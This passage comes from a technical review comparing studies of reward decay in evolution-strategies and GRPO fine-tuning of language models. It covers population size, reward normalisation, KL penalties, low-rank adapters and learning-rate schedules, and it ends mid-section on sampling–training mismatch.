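| Countdown | Qiu and colleagues | Seven models, 0.5B to 8B | 200 | 30 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 500 | Ended higher |
| Countdown | Dailey and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 800 | 30 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 500 | Kept rising |
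| Countdown, Math, Chemistry, BoolQ | Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 200 per task | 30 | 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 300 | Higher at 300 than at 100 |
| Sudoku | Dailey and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 800 | 30 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 500 | Kept rising |
| Sudoku | Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 800 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2,500 | Ended higher |
| ARC-AGI | Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 1,500 | Ended higher |
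| Short answers | Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 30 | 0.001, 0.0015 | Half of σ | 1,000 | High at the end |
| MATH | Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | 30 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | At least 336 | Best test score at 192 |
| MNIST | Dailey and colleagues | 60,000 weights | – | 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | Kept rising |

"Kept rising" means the researchers tracked the current model and saw it improve through nearly all of the run. "Ended higher" is much weaker. It means only that the last score was higher than the first, so it includes a model that gained 60 points and then lost 20.

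The runs that declined include those with the smallest populations in the table, so it is hard to attribute the decline to the task. With a larger population, the result on the same task might have been different.

Cho and Han provide the best evidence that changing the task doesn't remove the decay. They used the same settings on GSM8K (arithmetic) and TREC (sorting questions). The collapse described earlier happened on both tasks when they z-scored the rewards, and on neither when they used raw rewards, so in this case the update rule mattered far more than the task.

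Their setting was extreme, though. If their step size follows the same convention as Qiu and colleagues', random steps alone would have changed each weight by about 0.01 over 200 updates, more than twice as much as in the long Sudoku run. Two tasks that both collapse under that much noise might respond differently to less noise.

### Four tasks after 100 and 300 updates

Hoy and colleagues compare the widest range of tasks using one model and one set of settings. The tasks include math problems, chemistry knowledge questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that are each about a passage. They measured accuracy on 2,000 test questions per task, except for math, where they used 500.

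| Task | Accuracy before training | Gain in the first 100 ES updates | Gain in the next 200 ES updates | Total gain under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 54.6 points | 3.5 points | 54.0 points |
| Math | 61.8% | 10.6 points | 1.6 points | 7.0 points |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 4.7 points | 8.4 points | 11.5 points |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 3.5 points | 0.9 points | 2.9 points |

They report no decay on Countdown, Math, BoolQ or Chemistry. The ES score is higher at update 300 than at update 100 on all four, but the gains on Math and BoolQ are small enough to be chance. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, their difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points for Math and 1 point for BoolQ. The gains on Countdown and Chemistry are clearer.

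The four runs had also reached different stages. On Countdown, accuracy rose by about 0.55 points per update over the first 100 updates and by less than 0.02 over the next 200. Improvement slowed by a factor of roughly 13 on Math and 8 on BoolQ, and hardly slowed on Chemistry. The noise explanation predicts a decline only once the easy gains have run out, so the Chemistry run gives almost no evidence about whether that task decays. The Countdown run stopped at about the point where a decline would become plausible.

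Two scores also can't show what happened between them. If Countdown accuracy had reached 82% at update 200 and then fallen to its final 78.6%, the table would look the same.

The tasks also overlap. When the same model trained on several tasks in turn with ES, its accuracy on Chemistry rose from 63% to about 69% before it trained on any chemistry, which is slightly more than it gained from 100 updates of chemistry training. Some of the early rise on a task may therefore come from general improvements, such as following the answer format more reliably, and these could run out at a similar time on different tasks.

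### Why Countdown gave different results

Countdown is the most useful task for comparison because it appears in five of these papers. Liang and colleagues saw reward fall at every population size they tried, including 30, the size most of the other papers used. All seven models that Qiu and colleagues tested ended far above their starting accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 10.0% to 60.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 8.1% to 61.2%. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy level off, and in the other two papers it was still improving at the last measurement.

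The most obvious difference is run length. Liang and colleagues ran 2,000 updates, while everyone else stopped at 300 or 500. This could explain the whole disagreement if Liang and colleagues' run with a population of 30 peaked after about update 500, but if it peaked earlier, something else must differ too.

The model might be that other difference, since Liang and colleagues don't name theirs. But Qiu and colleagues tested models from two families, with a sixteenfold range of sizes and starting accuracies from 0.1% to 31.2%, and none had lost most of its gains by update 500. So if the model is the reason, Liang and colleagues' model was probably unusual, or the other models were declining too slowly for an end score to show it. The model that started at 31.2% still finished at 66.8%, even though a model that starts with more skill might peak sooner because it has less to learn.

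A small training set alone doesn't seem to cause an early decline. Three of the papers used only 200 puzzles, and their models still performed well on new puzzles after 300 or 500 updates. Liang and colleagues may have used fewer, as they did for GSM8K. With fewer puzzles, the training reward has less room to improve and the peak may come sooner.

Their step size could also have been larger. With z-scored rewards, doubling the step size would make reward peak in about half as many updates and then fall about twice as far. With raw rewards, their update numbers would be hard to compare with anyone else's.

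Scoring also differs between papers. In an example that Qiu and colleagues print, a correct Countdown answer in the right format earns a reward of 1.1, apparently 1 for the answer and 0.1 for the format, but the accuracies they report count only correct answers. A model that forgot the format would lose both parts of the reward, because the scoring program couldn't find its answer. This difference is unlikely to explain the disagreement, but a reward curve from one paper and an accuracy curve from another may have different shapes.

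I would give run length the most weight, because it is the only one of these differences we know is present in every comparison. Someone could test it fairly easily by using Qiu and colleagues' published code to continue a Countdown run from 500 to 2,000 updates.

### Why stopping at 500 updates can't rule out a decline

A slow decline can be almost invisible at step 500 and obvious later. In the earlier worked example with a flat curvature of 0.001, the reward looked stable at that point, and its drop from the peak would be less than one problem on a training set of 200. By step 2,000 the reward has fallen from 0.999 to 0.983, and it eventually settles at 0.949.

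The same applies to z-scored ES. Under the settings and reward spread assumed earlier, noise does most of its damage within 500 updates only in directions with curvature of about 40 or more. A landscape with hundreds of directions of curvature 10 would look stable in nearly all the Countdown runs.

The number of updates is only a rough guide to how much noise a run has accumulated. If nothing pulls the weights back, random steps change each weight by about α√(T/N) over T updates:

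| Run | Updates | Random change per weight |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, Qiu and colleagues' settings | 1,500 | 0.0016 |
| Countdown, Qiu and colleagues' settings | 500 | 0.0020 |
| Countdown, Hoy and colleagues' settings | 300 | 0.0024 |
| Countdown, 2,000 updates with N = 30 and α = 0.0005 | 2,000 | 0.0041 |
| Sudoku, Qiu and colleagues' settings | 2,500 | 0.0044 |

The ARC-AGI run had three times as many updates as the Countdown runs but less random movement, because it used a smaller step size and a larger population, so it is a weaker test of the noise explanation than its length suggests. The fourth row assumes that Liang and colleagues used the usual step size.

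### Longer runs on other tasks

The Sudoku run is the strongest evidence that long exposure to constant noise needn't destroy what a model has learned. Qiu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4×4 puzzles for 2,500 updates. Its accuracy on 200 test puzzles rose from 2% to 66.5%, or to 69.5% according to another figure in the same paper. The model kept this gain even though its weights had probably undergone slightly more random movement than those in Liang and colleagues' longest run with a population of 30.

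A large decline is still possible, since the model might have solved 90% of the puzzles at update 1,000 and fewer by the end. Without the scores in between, the run limits how much of the gain could have been lost but doesn't show whether any was.

On ARC-AGI, which asks for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 29.5%. The same limitation applies.

The experiment on short answers used only two training prompts for 1,000 updates. Its reward is 1 when an answer is exactly as long as the shortest correct one and 0 when the lengths differ by 2,000 characters. On eight other prompts, the final average reward was 0.889 with the smaller of the two σ values in the table and 0.919 with the larger, or differences of about 220 and 160 characters. So the models didn't collapse, though their reward was still below the maximum.

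The close agreement between the four seeds isn't evidence of stability, because the noise explanation also predicts that repeat runs will decline together.

The weight changes in this experiment also looked different from those on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues compared the sizes of the changes with what a random walk would produce. They found a close match for most models on Countdown, but more small changes than expected in the short-answer runs. Rounding could produce this surplus, as could a pull that held many weights near their starting values. The difference may mean that the landscape depends on the task, but the two experiments also ran for different numbers of updates.

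The MATH run contains a weak hint of a decline. Qiu and colleagues' best checkpoint on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems similar to the training problems, came from update 192. Accuracy on MATH500 was therefore lower at a checkpoint from update 336, which they chose for its high average over five sets of problems. But they picked the earlier checkpoint because it had the highest MATH500 score, so luck probably raised that score, and 500 problems give a standard error of about 2 points. A small decline on one test set isn't good evidence of decay when the average across all five is high.

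Dailey and colleagues trained a small image network to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST, and it improved throughout training. This is a poor test of the explanation because the network started from random weights, so few of its flat directions are likely to have started close enough to their optimum to add to a decline.

### GRPO on different tasks

There is even less evidence about how GRPO's reward depends on the task. Hoy and colleagues report only one GRPO score per task, and they lowered the learning rate during training, so their runs don't test what happens when the settings stay fixed.

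Other researchers treat a plateau as the normal outcome on GSM8K. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) starts from an empirical rule that reward rises quickly at first, then more and more slowly towards a fixed level. It derives this rule as a special case of a damped oscillator with random noise, similar to a weight on a spring slowed by friction. With weak damping, the oscillator would overshoot and swing back, so a similar equation could also produce a peak. Momentum would cause that fall, rather than noise building up in flat directions.

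A plateau on GSM8K suggests that GRPO's reward doesn't necessarily decay on that dataset. It doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues' GRPO curves, which may have come from different settings.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a rise and collapse in self-training, where a language model goes through a series of training campaigns. The paper compares GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning method with noisier updates. For a 7-billion-parameter model, both methods had about the same gap in performance within a campaign and about the same rate of severe collapse. GRPO did better mainly because more of its progress carried over from one campaign to the next.

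This is some evidence against noise as the cause in that setting, because less noisy updates should have made the declines shallower. Self-training can also fail for a separate reason, because the model learns from its own output, which may get worse as the model does.

### How the training examples matter

The number of training examples doesn't predict which runs declined. Runs with 2, 200 and 800 examples all ended with good scores, and one with 100 declined. But these runs also differ from one another in many other ways, so the comparison can't show much about the effect of the number of examples.

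A task's difficulty can differ between studies even when the model and dataset are the same. Cho and Han measured an accuracy of about 47% on GSM8K for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before training. Liang and colleagues measured 80% for the same model on a sample of GSM8K problems. The prompts, length limits or scoring rules presumably differed. After successful training with raw rewards, Cho and Han's model reached about 55%, still well below where Liang and colleagues' model started. Cho and Han's model therefore had much more room to improve, which could affect when the reward peaks.

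The number of problems scored in each update has a more predictable effect. Cho and Han worked out how often a perturbed model and its mirror image, with the opposite change to the weights, get exactly the same score. For B right-or-wrong problems, the chance of a tie is about

q ≈ 1 / √(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

where p is the accuracy and ρ measures how strongly the two models tend to get the same problems right. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they observed ties in 40% of pairs with 4 problems, 19% with 16 and 12.5% with 32. With two pairs and 16 problems, both pairs tie in only about 4% of updates. Ties were therefore too rare to explain the collapse.

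When the scores don't tie, the difference may still be mostly luck. Under the same assumptions, the scores of two equally good models typically differ by about two answers out of 16, or about 0.13 as a share of the problems. With 800 problems, as in Dailey and colleagues' runs, the typical difference would be about 0.02.

In z-scored ES, the reward eventually lost to noise is proportional to the spread of the perturbed models' rewards. If most of that spread comes from lucky and unlucky answers, scoring four times as many problems per update would halve both the spread and the reward lost. This is a reason to expect a shallower decay when each update scores more problems, even if the total number of training problems stays the same.

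### How the reward matters

Changing the reward can change the shape of the curve, even when the model, prompts and training method stay the same. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on conversations between children and their caregivers. They then fine-tuned it to reply to a caregiver as a child would, using four different rewards with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies.

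| Reward | How it scores a reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Words shared with a reply from a larger model, from 0 to 1 | Stayed low for a long time, then rose steadily |
| Similar meaning | Closeness in meaning to the larger model's reply, from 0 to 1 | Rose gradually, by a modest amount |
| Rating | Another model's rating of the reply, from 0 to 5 | Rose by about 0.5, then fell from about step 3,000 |
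| Teacher confidence | How likely the larger model finds the reply, compared with ten of its own, from −1 to 1 | Rose from about 0.2 to 0.6, then dipped to about 0.5 |

The first three runs are the fairest to compare because they used the same settings and the same 220,000 caregiver remarks. For the teacher confidence run, Padovani and colleagues lowered the learning rate, weakened the KL penalty and used fewer remarks. The late dip in that run could come from any of these changes.

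The rating fell early in the first pass through the data, which took 13,750 steps. The model had not yet begun a second pass, so memorising the training prompts is an unlikely cause.

Padovani and colleagues suggest that the larger model's single reply may have been too different from the small model's replies to guide the small model well. This doesn't fit the decline in the rating, because the rating model, as they describe it, receives only the caregiver's remark and the small model's reply. Also, the two rewards that clearly depend on the larger model's reply kept rising.

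The scale of the reward may matter more. Ratings go up to 5 and the other two scores only up to 1, so the same KL penalty restrains the model less when it is trained on ratings. The rating model also rarely gave a 0 or a 5, which left fewer scores to distinguish good replies from bad ones.

Noise could still be involved, because changing the reward changes the landscape and the errors in each update. But Padovani and colleagues also saw sudden drops in reward and crashes during PPO training, and they hadn't searched extensively for good settings. If each curve comes from a single run, chance might explain part of the difference between rewards. Repeating the rating run with several seeds, and with the ratings divided by five, would show how much of the decline comes from chance or scale.

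Cho and Han's comparison of two rewards under ES is harder to interpret. The first reward was the fraction of correct answers, and runs that used it failed with populations of two or four pairs. The second was the average log-probability that the model gave to the correct answers, which changes smoothly with the weights and almost never ties. Training with this reward went nearly the same way at every population size.

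However, the smooth reward was used to train the 13-billion-parameter OPT model to judge whether film reviews are positive, while the other runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and z-scored rewards. Any of these differences could have contributed. Training one model on one task with both rewards, for long enough to see a late decline, would give a much better answer.

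## Which settings and model sizes bring the decay on, and which prevent it?

With evolution strategies, a small population causes the decay in a small model, and a larger population prevents it for at least 300 updates. There are far fewer controlled comparisons for GRPO. In one experiment, a KL penalty and low-rank adapters each prevented a collapse, but the result doesn't show whether noise caused the collapse.

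### Population size and model size

Ba and colleagues provide the best independent test. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K using ES with populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64, and published the smoothed training reward at three points in each run.

| Model size | N | Update 100 | Update 200 | Update 300 | Change, 100 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.442 | −0.036 |
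| 0.5B | 16 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.494 | −0.009 |
| 0.5B | 32 | 0.510 | 0.518 | 0.525 | +0.015 |
| 0.5B | 64 | 0.509 | 0.520 | 0.529 | +0.020 |
| 1.5B | 8 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.828 | +0.007 |
| 1.5B | 16 | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.839 | +0.014 |
| 1.5B | 32 | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.845 | +0.019 |
| 1.5B | 64 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.844 | +0.019 |
| 3B | 8 | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.890 | −0.001 |
| 3B | 16 | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.900 | +0.006 |
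| 3B | 32 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.900 | +0.004 |
| 3B | 64 | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.903 | +0.007 |

In the smallest model, reward falls with a population of 8, falls slightly with 16, and rises with 32 or 64. In the two larger models, reward does not clearly decline even with a population of 8, though that population still gives the lowest reward.

The noise explanation predicts how the loss of reward should shrink as the population grows. In the quadratic model, the reward lost to noise at any point in a run is proportional to 1/N, so a run should fall behind the N = 64 run in proportion to 1/N − 1/64. For populations of 8, 16 and 32, these shortfalls are in the ratio 7 : 3 : 1. The next table uses the N = 8 shortfall at update 300 to predict the other two.

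| Model size | Shortfall at N = 8 | N = 16, predicted | N = 16, observed | N = 32, predicted | N = 32, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.087 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 1.5B | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| 3B | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The fit is good for the smallest model at N = 16, and the other differences are small enough to be mostly chance.

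We can also check whether the noise is strong enough. In Liang and colleagues' perturbation tests, noise with σ = 0.001 lowered the GSM8K score by 9 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by about 1 point for the 3-billion-parameter model. From these losses we can calculate the total curvature, and from that how much reward the noise should remove in each update. If Ba and colleagues used the same step size as in their main runs (0.00025), the gap between N = 8 and N = 64 should have widened between updates 100 and 300 by about 0.12 in the smaller model and about 0.014 in the larger one. It widened by 0.056 and 0.009.

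The prediction is too high by a factor of about two, which is reasonable because it ignores the pull that repairs some of the damage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model is harder to check because its average loss was near zero at σ = 0.001 but 13 points at σ = 0.003. The 13-point loss implies a widening of 0.020, and the observed widening was 0.013.

This is the strongest quantitative evidence that noise is a cause of the decline under ES. It doesn't show that the damage comes from a large group of nearly flat directions, because the calculation uses only the total curvature.

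Overfitting is an unlikely explanation here, because 300 updates with batches of 64 problems go through the GSM8K training set fewer than three times.

### How far to trust the comparison

Only the smallest model's fall at N = 8 is clearly larger than the variation between batches. Differences in batch difficulty could shift that model's change between updates 100 and 300 by up to about 0.008 (one standard deviation). Its fall of 0.009 at N = 16 could therefore be chance, though that run also fell by 0.029 relative to the N = 64 run, which probably saw the same batches. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's small rise at N = 8 could be chance too.

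Ba and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used, and all the results come from one task and one family of models. Their program scores only the perturbed models during training, so the published rewards are probably averages over those models. The current, unperturbed model may have declined less, or not at all. The table starts at update 100, so it doesn't show how much the reward rose first.

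Initial skill rose with model size. The smallest model started at about half the possible reward and the largest at about nine-tenths, so the larger models may have been more stable because they already knew the task. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on a task it usually fails would help separate the effects of size and initial skill.

Ba and colleagues conclude that larger models need smaller populations, because a population of 16 (N = 16) ended within 0.01 of the N = 64 reward in the two larger models but not in the smallest. That threshold is too loose for the largest model, whose reward rose by only 0.007 between updates 100 and 300 at N = 64. A run that learned nothing over that period would also have met it. The shortfall at N = 16 was about 26% of the N = 64 gain in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 41% in the 3-billion-parameter model. The results show a clear advantage of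 size only between the smallest model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

The 1.5-billion-parameter results also seem to conflict with those of Liang and colleagues, who saw reward decay in the same model on GSM8K with a population of 30. But if Liang and colleagues used the usual step size of 0.0005, each of their updates added about as much noise as an update with a population of 8 and half the step size. Their run was also longer, and they trained on 100 problems instead of several thousand, so the useful gains may have run out sooner. Continuing Ba and colleagues' N = 8 run to 1,000 updates would show whether the two results disagree.

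Using a larger model does little to prevent collapse if the noise is strong enough. In Cho and Han's experiments with two perturbation pairs, z-scored runs collapsed even at 7 billion parameters. If their step size of 0.001 follows the usual convention, noise would initially have lowered that model's accuracy by about half a point per update. Over 200 updates, losses at that rate would be more than enough to eliminate all the model's ability.

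### Reward normalisation

The two groups that tested reward normalisation disagree about it. Ba and colleagues call z-scoring a key ingredient of effective training, because their z-scored run earned higher rewards than their unnormalised one. Cho and Han recommend against it for very small populations, because turning it off stopped the collapse.

The two groups were probably comparing z-scoring with different baselines. Cho and Han test each direction forwards and backwards and use the difference in reward, so any reward that the two perturbed models share cancels out. Ba and colleagues test each direction only once. If they used the raw rewards, as in their printed formula, every perturbation received a large positive weight, whether or not it helped.

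Suppose the rewards average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.02. At the same step size, z-scoring makes the useful part of each update 50 times larger, but the random part only about 1.25 times larger. Most of this advantage comes from subtracting the mean, which doesn't require dividing by the standard deviation.

When Cho and Han turned normalisation off, they also shortened the updates. They kept the same step-size setting, but the raw score differences were typically about 0.13, so the unnormalised updates were only about an eighth as long. Cho and Han attribute the rescue to updates that shrink when reward differences shrink, but shorter updates throughout the run might have been enough. A z-scored run with an eighth of the step size would test this.

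Turning normalisation off also didn't guarantee learning. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved on both TREC and GSM8K, but the smallest model improved on TREC and held steady on GSM8K. Cho and Han suggest that it started with too little skill at maths problems.

### Perturbation scale

Very small and very large perturbations both slowed learning in Dailey and colleagues' 300-update comparison on Sudoku. In longer runs, σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.00025 led to much less progress than σ = 0.001, even though the smaller perturbations produced more models that beat the current one.

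Small perturbations let fine-scale jumps in the reward hide the real differences between directions, and large ones let curvature hide them. Dailey and colleagues' formulas put the best value at

σ\* = (2τ² / tr(Q²))^¼

where τ is the size of the fine-scale jumps and tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures. Ba and colleagues give a different reason for avoiding small perturbations, which is that the search may overfit the observed rewards and get stuck, but they don't report a test.

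Liang and colleagues suggest lowering σ late in training to reduce noise. In z-scored ES this wouldn't shorten the random steps unless the step size fell too. It could still help if curvature grows during training, as Dailey and colleagues' results suggest, because the best σ then gets smaller. A σ that suits the original model may later give poor estimates of the uphill direction. This effect is weak, however, because the best σ is inversely proportional to the fourth root of tr(Q²), so tr(Q²) has to grow sixteenfold before the best σ halves.

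### Group size and temperature in GRPO

The evidence is much weaker for GRPO's group size than for ES populations, because Liang and colleagues published only noisy curves without final values. They suggest, but don't test, that a lower sampling temperature would reduce the noise. A lower temperature would make the answers in a group more alike, which could remove useful differences along with the noise.

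GRPO with small groups can work well on the same data. Ba and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of eight, a learning rate of 0.000001 and a KL penalty. After two passes through the training set, its average accuracy on new problems had risen from 70.3% to 78.1%, so a group size of eight doesn't by itself cause an early collapse. Accuracy could still have fallen slightly from an earlier peak before the final measurement. We can't tell which difference from Liang and colleagues' runs mattered, because the learning rate in those runs is unknown.

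### KL penalties and low-rank adapters

A KL penalty should reduce reward decay caused by noise. For small changes in the weights, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic, so the penalty acts like extra curvature centred on the original model. It pulls the weights back along any direction that changes the model's answers, including directions in which the reward is nearly flat.

In the earlier worked example, suppose the penalty adds a curvature of 0.01 in every direction. This doubles the pull in the 100 flat directions and raises the noise floor from 0.949 to 0.974. The stiff direction hardly changes, because its own pull is 100 times stronger than the penalty's. The penalty does so little harm here because the flat directions start at their optimum. If they started further from it, the penalty would also hold back useful learning.

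*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without this penalty. It also tests low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains a correction, the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. At rank 16, a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix has 32,000 numbers to train instead of a million.

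Gemma-3-1B-it, a model with about a billion parameters, was trained on GSM8K for 300 GRPO steps. The reward combined correctness and format, so it could exceed 1. When all the weights were trained without a KL penalty, the reward ended at zero. With the penalty, it ended at 3.0. With rank-16 adapters, it ended just below 4.0, with or without the penalty.

The adapters also kept the model's outputs closer to the original model's. Their KL divergence stayed at about a tenth of that in full fine-tuning, and the explicit penalty reduced it only modestly further. Rottman and colleagues derive an upper limit on the divergence that grows with rank, but they prove it only for a simplified single-layer model.

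This is good evidence that constraints can prevent a severe failure, but weak evidence about its cause. The noise explanation predicts that the reward settles at a floor, but doesn't require that floor to be zero. A reward of zero means the model had lost even the required format. A KL penalty would also help against many other failures, including exploiting flaws in the reward. The experiment used a single seed, and the same learning rate needn't produce equally large changes in an adapter and a full weight matrix. Lowering the learning rate for full fine-tuning might also have worked.

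Drifting further from the original model didn't necessarily lower performance, either. From rank 4 to rank 128, KL divergence rose with rank in all three model families that Rottman and colleagues tested. Without the penalty, Gemma's accuracy on new GSM8K problems also rose, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128. With the penalty, it ranged from 46.4% to 50.4% without a steady trend. These differences are only a few times the sampling error, but they don't suggest that more drift lowered accuracy.

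Adapters would be more informative in an ES experiment, where the amount of noise is known. Lowering an adapter's rank reduces the number of trained parameters, which leaves fewer directions in which noise can build up. If noise in many directions causes the decay, reward should fall less at lower ranks, provided the step size is adjusted to keep the initial learning speed the same.

### The choice of optimiser

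The optimiser affects whether GRPO's noise fades as the model succeeds. As more groups contain only right answers, the gradient should shrink. But Rottman and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. If all the gradients shrink gradually, AdamW restores much of the original step size. Noise could therefore stay strong until nearly every group has identical rewards. A run with plain gradient descent and the same initial step size would test this, but the published GRPO experiments on this decay don't compare optimisers.

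Other optimisers try to measure the curvature and adjust to it. Seung, Lee and Ko propose one in *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a relative of ES that learns how far to perturb the weights in different directions. They want to reduce the variance of the update and find better search directions. They don't address the rise and later decay of reward.

An ideal version of such a method would adjust the optimiser's steps so that every direction settled at the same rate, which would make it a useful test. The quadratic model produces a peak only because stiff directions settle before flat ones, so with equal rates the expected reward could not rise and then fall, even with the same amount of noise. A method that corrects only the few stiffest directions would only partly equalise the rates.

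### Early stopping

Liang and colleagues propose three remedies without testing them: stopping early, reducing the noise during training and shrinking the step size once progress slows. The simplest is early stopping, which involves scoring the model regularly on separate prompts and keeping the best version.

In ES, this requires scoring the current model as well as its perturbed copies. Dailey and colleagues add one evaluation per update, which increases the number of evaluations by only about 3% when the population is 30. The remedy works whatever the cause of the decline, so its success doesn't show whether noise is the cause.

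Limiting the number of updates can also reduce how much the model learns on the current task. Hoy and colleagues limited ES to 100 updates per task to protect performance on earlier tasks, although 300 gave better results on the task being trained.

### Larger populations and smaller steps

Increasing the population and reducing the step size both lower the noise. In z-scored ES, they are also interchangeable in an important sense. If nothing pulls the weights back, T updates add random movement with a variance per weight of

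α²T/N = (αT)² / (NT)

αT sets how far the updates can move the weights uphill, and NT is the number of perturbed models scored. For the same uphill distance and the same number of evaluations, the total noise is therefore the same, whether one uses a few updates with a large population or many small updates with a small one. Cho and Han prove a similar result for raw rewards that change smoothly with the weights. If the step size grows in proportion to the population, neither the total useful movement nor the total noise depends on N.

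A larger population therefore helps only if the step size doesn't grow with it. Its practical advantage is that computers can score the perturbed models in parallel. Testing each direction both forwards and backwards might also reduce noise, but Ba and colleagues found that it improved neither training reward nor held-out accuracy for the same number of evaluations.

Comparing the effects of smaller steps and a larger population can show whether noise or overshooting causes the decline. If the steps are so long that the weights jump past the optimum in a stiff direction, smaller steps will help, but a larger population won't, because increasing the population leaves the useful part of the step unchanged. Ba and colleagues' smallest model stopped declining when they increased only the population, which suggests that noise was the cause.

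Increasing the population only when progress slows could also save computation. In the worked example, quadrupling the population size N at the reward peak (step 33) gives a reward of 0.991 at step 500. Using the larger population from the start gives 0.992, and never increasing it gives 0.968. Ba and colleagues didn't test this, since they kept the population fixed during each run.

Shrinking the steps follows from Dailey and colleagues' formula for the expected gain of one update. The step size that gives the largest gain is

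α = N f|g| / tr(Q)

where f, as before, measures how closely the perturbed models' rewards track the slope. The best step therefore gets shorter as the slope flattens near the top. In the worked example, cutting α to a tenth at step 33 keeps the reward at about 0.997 through step 500.

Lowering the learning rate is much better at preventing a decay than at repairing one, because it also slows the return to the optimum. Once the example has settled at its noise floor, cutting α tenfold takes about 3,500 steps to recover half of the possible gain, while quadrupling N takes about 350 steps to recover half of its own, smaller gain. Noise could therefore still be the cause if reward doesn't recover soon after a cut in the learning rate.

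The best evidence that shrinking the update steps helps comes from supervised training, where a model learns to predict given text. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, which is unconnected with Liang and colleagues' paper, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters. Loss fell much faster once they began lowering the learning rate, which sets the step size, and the best results came from lowering it only during the last 5 to 10% of training. This fits the idea that noise was keeping the loss high. But the loss was already falling before they lowered the rate, so the experiment is only an analogy for a reward that has begun to decay.

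Hoy and colleagues got good final accuracy using GRPO with a decaying learning rate, but they didn't compare it with a constant rate, so it's unclear whether the schedule prevented a decline. The most useful experiment would resume training from a model saved just before the peak, with some copies at the original rate and others at a lower one. A decline only at the original rate would show that step size matters, but telling noise from overshooting would also require a run with a larger batch at that rate.

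### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging may be the clearest test, though it isn't on Liang and colleagues' list. An average over one run has to cover a long period because the weights drift slowly in flat directions. Averaging the final weights of separate runs avoids this problem, since each run starts from the same model but adds its own random movement.

If noise within one basin caused the decay, the averaged model should score better than the individual models. In the worked example, averaging four decayed runs would raise the reward from 0.949 to 0.987 without further training. Averaging wouldn't remove a mistake that all the runs had learned.

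Hoy and colleagues' mixtures of ES and GRPO models had good accuracy. This suggests that averaging can work on real models, since a half-and-half mixture keeps only about half of the random displacement from ES. However, those models hadn't visibly decayed, so the same test still needs to be done on several decayed ES runs. If their average performed poorly, the result would be harder to interpret than a good one, because the runs might have ended in different basins.

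## What else makes training reward collapse in policy-gradient fine-tuning?

Training reward can also collapse because updates point in the wrong direction or suddenly become too large. Either can happen without noise slowly building up in flat directions. GRPO is exposed to both because, as a policy-gradient method, it computes how each sampled answer's probability depends on the weights. ES doesn't compute this, so most of these causes can't affect it.

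Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, give a formula that helps to separate the possible causes. Let g be the true slope of the reward, b a systematic error in the estimated slope, V the variance of the random error, and L the largest curvature. On average, one update with step size α changes the reward by at least

α(1 − ½Lα)|g|² + α(1 − Lα) g·b − ½Lα²(V + |b|²)

The first term is useful progress. The second is the effect of the systematic error, which lowers the reward if b points downhill. The third is like the noise penalty described earlier but also includes the systematic error.

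For small steps, the first two terms shrink in proportion to α and the third in proportion to α². A learning rate ten times lower therefore cuts the harm from noise per unit of progress to a tenth, but doesn't change the effect of a systematic error relative to progress. Sampling more answers per update reduces V but not b.

### Different software for sampling and training

GRPO programs usually sample answers with software built for fast generation and compute gradients with separate training software. Both use the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in a different order, and rounding makes the results differ slightly. This can damage training in four steps:

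1. The sampling software draws answers from a distribution μ, while the training software assigns them slightly different probabilities, π.
2. The update treats answers from μ as if they came from π, so it gives some answers too much weight and others too little. This is a systematic error.
3. Small differences multiply over a long answer. If the two probabilities differed by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the answer's total probability would be off by 35% after 300 tokens and by a factor of 20 after 3,000.
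4. As training continues, the gap widens and the updates get worse.

GRPO's clip doesn't catch this, because the standard ratio ρ compares two probabilities that both come from the training software.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested the effect on problems where a near-perfect score was within reach. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the 1,460 problems from the MATH collection that it solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Each training batch had 64 problems with eight answers each.

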